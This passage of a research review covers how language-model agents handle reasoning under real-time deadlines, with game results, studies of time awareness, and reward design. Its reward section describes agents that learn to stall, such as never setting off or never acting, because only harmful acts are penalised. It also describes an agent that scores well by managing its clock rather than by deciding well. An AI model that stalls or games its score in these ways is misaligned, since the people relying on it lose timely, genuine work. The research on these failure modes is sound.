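| 400 | Trained in a paused world | 50.8 | 0.0 | 49.2 |
| | Capped budget | 0.0 | 2.8 | 97.2 |
| | Real-time reasoning training | 3.4 | 2.0 | 94.6 |
| 200 | Trained in a paused world | 92.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| | Capped budget | 0.0 | 72.2 | 27.8 |
| | Real-time reasoning training | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91.8 |
| 100 | Trained in a paused world | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
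| | Capped budget | 0.0 | 72.7 | 27.3 |
| | Real-time reasoning training | 11.6 | 0.1 | 88.3 |
| 50 | Trained in a paused world | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Capped budget | 0.0 | 75.8 | 24.2 |
| | Real-time reasoning training | 19.0 | 11.7 | 69.3 |

At the fastest speed, the agent from the paused world lost every one of these games because a car hit the frog while the agent was still reasoning. It never made a bad move, so an evaluator who looked only at the quality of its moves would have found no problem.

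The capped agent always moved in time, but at 50 tokens per update it made a fatal logical error in 75.8 per cent of games. The agent with real-time training won 69.3 per cent of games, 45 percentage points more than the capped agent. At 400 tokens, though, the capped agent did slightly better. A simple cap may be enough when the environment changes slowly, as long as it allows enough tokens for the reasoning.

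The sharp fall between 400 and 200 tokens suggests that some moves in this game need more than 200 tokens of thought, which the capped agent can never spend on one move. The agent with real-time training can let several updates pass while the frog is safe and move quickly when it isn't. This would explain how it keeps both kinds of failure low, but a direct test would need to compare how long it reasons in safe and dangerous positions.

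Both agents that trained under time limits did much better in unfamiliar games than those that hadn't. Averaged over all speeds, they earned 83 and 61 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 18 per cent for both the paused-world agent and AgileThinker, which pairs a fast model with a slow one. AgileThinker was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had at most 400 tokens per update, whereas it had at least 4,000 in its original tests.

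Even the best agent failed by inaction in 19 per cent of games at the fastest speed. A machine that could injure someone would still need a safe default action and a staleness deadline that its software enforces without the model.

### Whether language models notice time passing

An agent can manage its time only if it has some idea of how much has passed. In Schneider and colleagues' games, the agent can track time by the new states that appear in its reasoning. Most language-model agents get no such signal.

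Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time at the speed of normal speech, 150 words per minute. The agents knew this, so they could have worked out that 240 seconds would allow about 600 words at most. When the agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, learned the time limit only once, at the start, they reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations. This rose to 32 per cent when they also saw the remaining time with every message. Their offers were about equally good in both cases.

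When the limit was a number of messages, the same agents reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time, even with only five messages. They can clearly negotiate quickly if they can count what they have left. It is less clear why they do worse when the limit is in seconds. They may lose track of time, or they may know that it is short and fail to act on it. A reminder to act with urgency, which didn't state the time left, led to more deals than the countdown did, which favours the second explanation. In later tests, telling models to estimate the remaining time helped some and hurt others.

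Constantly reminding an agent to hurry is a risky fix outside a negotiation. It would put the same pressure on an agent with an hour left as on one with a minute left, and could lead either to make an irreversible payment that it should have checked first.

The effect also varied between models. Remaining-time updates raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45 to 72 per cent but made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B without reasoning, which stayed at about 31 per cent. With reasoning on and no updates, Qwen3-8B made no deals. It wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and used up its time after a few turns.

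A related skill is judging when old information needs checking. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave models conversations in which an agent had looked something up, such as a share price or a regulation, and the user asked about it again some time later. People judged whether the agent should look it up again or answer from the earlier result, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on cases that needed a new check and its accuracy on cases that didn't, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

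The best of 18 models scored just above 55 per cent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 per cent with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models check more often, whether or not the information was still good. Reasoning hardly helped the Qwen3 models, and timestamps came up in fewer than 4 per cent of their reasoning texts. A general reminder that time had passed made little difference, but detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

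Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained several small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of preferred and rejected decisions. Agreement with people rose sharply in all of them on scenarios that the training hadn't covered. This suggests that the models' earlier disagreement with people came more from a lack of training in using the time than from an inability to read it.

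Models are also poor at predicting their own speed. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that models from four families predicted that tasks would take four to seven times as long as they did, often giving estimates of minutes for work that took seconds. In tasks with several steps, the estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. An agent that overestimates in this way might skip a five-second safety check because it predicts the check will take half a minute.

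More encouragingly, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models can shorten their answers for a user in a hurry without losing accuracy. They also report that awareness of time varies with model size and reasoning ability. But noticing without a prompt that a deadline is near is harder than responding to a user who says "hurry". Until models improve, the surrounding software should at least give them the current time, the age of each observation and the time left.

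### Rewards that teach stalling or haste

An agent that can tell the time still has to learn how long to think, and what it learns depends on the reward. If training penalises only harmful acts, the agent does best to think for as long as it can, because in the loss model the probability of a wrong decision keeps falling as it thinks. An agent that never acts is never penalised. If training penalises only lateness, the agent does best to act at once, even if it acts badly.

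An agent trained with both penalties learns a thinking time that depends on their ratio. The table uses the earlier example, in which a wrong decision does 1,000 units of harm and each second of delay does 10 units of actual harm. It assumes training finds the best strategy for the reward it is given.

| Penalty per second in training | Thinking time the agent learns | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|
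| None | No limit | Grows without limit |
| 1 | 31.8 s | 338 |
| 5 | 15.7 s | 217 |
| 10 (the real cost) | 8.8 s | 198 |
| 20 | 1.8 s | 228 |
| Penalty for lateness only | 0 s | 250 |

The designer needs only a rough estimate of the harm from delay to set the penalty. If the penalty is half or twice the actual harm, the loss rises by at most about 16 per cent. But a penalty ten times too low makes the agent perform worse than one that doesn't think at all.

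An agent can also learn to stall when its reward includes progress, if the penalties are too large in comparison. In Ramstedt and Pal's driving task, the agent earns reward for its speed along the road and loses some when it touches a pedestrian or another car. Suppose that it earns 1 point for each second of driving and loses 1,000 for a collision. If it can't get the risk of a collision below 1 in 1,000 per second, it earns most by never setting off. And if the reward counts only the collisions that the car causes, the agent earns the same whether it parks at the kerb or in the middle of the lane.

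According to *AgentTime* (2026), a method called Timely Machine rewards models for using their whole time budget. This makes sense in an exam, where finishing early earns nothing, but not for an agent that has to close a water valve to stop a flat flooding, because the flooding would continue until the budget ran out.

When a deadline is very harsh, a high score may show that an agent avoids running out of time without showing that it decides well. Muppidi and colleagues tried a version of Speed Hex in which a player who ran out of time lost at once. The gate could then win largely by managing its clock carefully, while opponents that searched more deeply often lost on time. For this reason, they used the milder rule in their main experiments.

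The safest approach is probably to include the consequences of delay directly in the reward, as in the games above. The simulated pipe keeps leaking while the agent reasons, and the reward depends on the total damage, whether the agent caused it by acting or by failing to act. The agent then has a reason to close the valve before thinking further, without being told to. The training tasks also need to include cases where acting too quickly causes damage, such as making a payment that the agent can't reverse. If every emergency in training rewards a quick response, the agent may learn to always act quickly.

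A designer could also set separate limits on close calls, wrong decisions and late arrivals, as Iqbal did when testing robots in corridors. An agent that stalls would then fail on lateness even if it never did anything wrong, and a good average couldn't hide either kind of failure.

There is little direct evidence on how training for caution affects an agent whose environment keeps changing while it thinks. In the closest experiment, a street simulation by Xu and colleagues, training penalised collisions both while the robot moved and while it reasoned. The trained robot had far fewer collisions and advanced further with each decision, so it didn't learn to stall. But it was compared with the same model before training, not with one trained under different penalties. Schneider and colleagues compared training methods but didn't vary the penalty for harmful moves. A proper test would train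 otherwise identical agents with different penalties for harmful acts and for harm during delay, then count both kinds of failure at several speeds. Without such a test, the claim that penalising only one kind of harm causes stalling or haste rests mainly on the mathematics.

### From games to real deadlines

A game lets an agent learn from failures that would be unacceptable elsewhere. Schneider and colleagues' model played more than 160,000 games in each training run. A street robot can't learn from that many collisions, so it would have to train in a simulator, and that simulator would have to model accurately what happens during a delay. Increasing the time pressure over the course of training would also require a simulator, because a designer can't slow down a real street at the start.

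The gate depends even more on simulation, because its planner needs an exact model of the game to predict the state of the game when its move takes effect. No such model exists for pedestrians or financial markets, and an error in the forecast would grow with every extra frame of search. The gate also chooses from only four search times, which the researchers set by hand for each game.

Measuring time in tokens leaves out some of the delay that a deployed agent faces. On a busy server, 50 tokens may take one second now and five seconds a minute later, so an agent that has learned to count tokens could still miss a deadline set in seconds. The games used by Muppidi and colleagues ran in real time, but with delays of less than half a second, far shorter than those of most language-model agents.

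It is also unclear how model size affects the results of this training. Schneider and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model in two simple games with few possible moves. Much larger models also have trouble deliberating in real time, since extra reasoning barely helped GPT-6 Astra when Aggarwal and Welleck's games ran at normal speed. A larger model might learn more from this training because it already makes better use of its reasoning. But it would also generate tokens more slowly on the same hardware, so it would have to use fewer of them for each decision.
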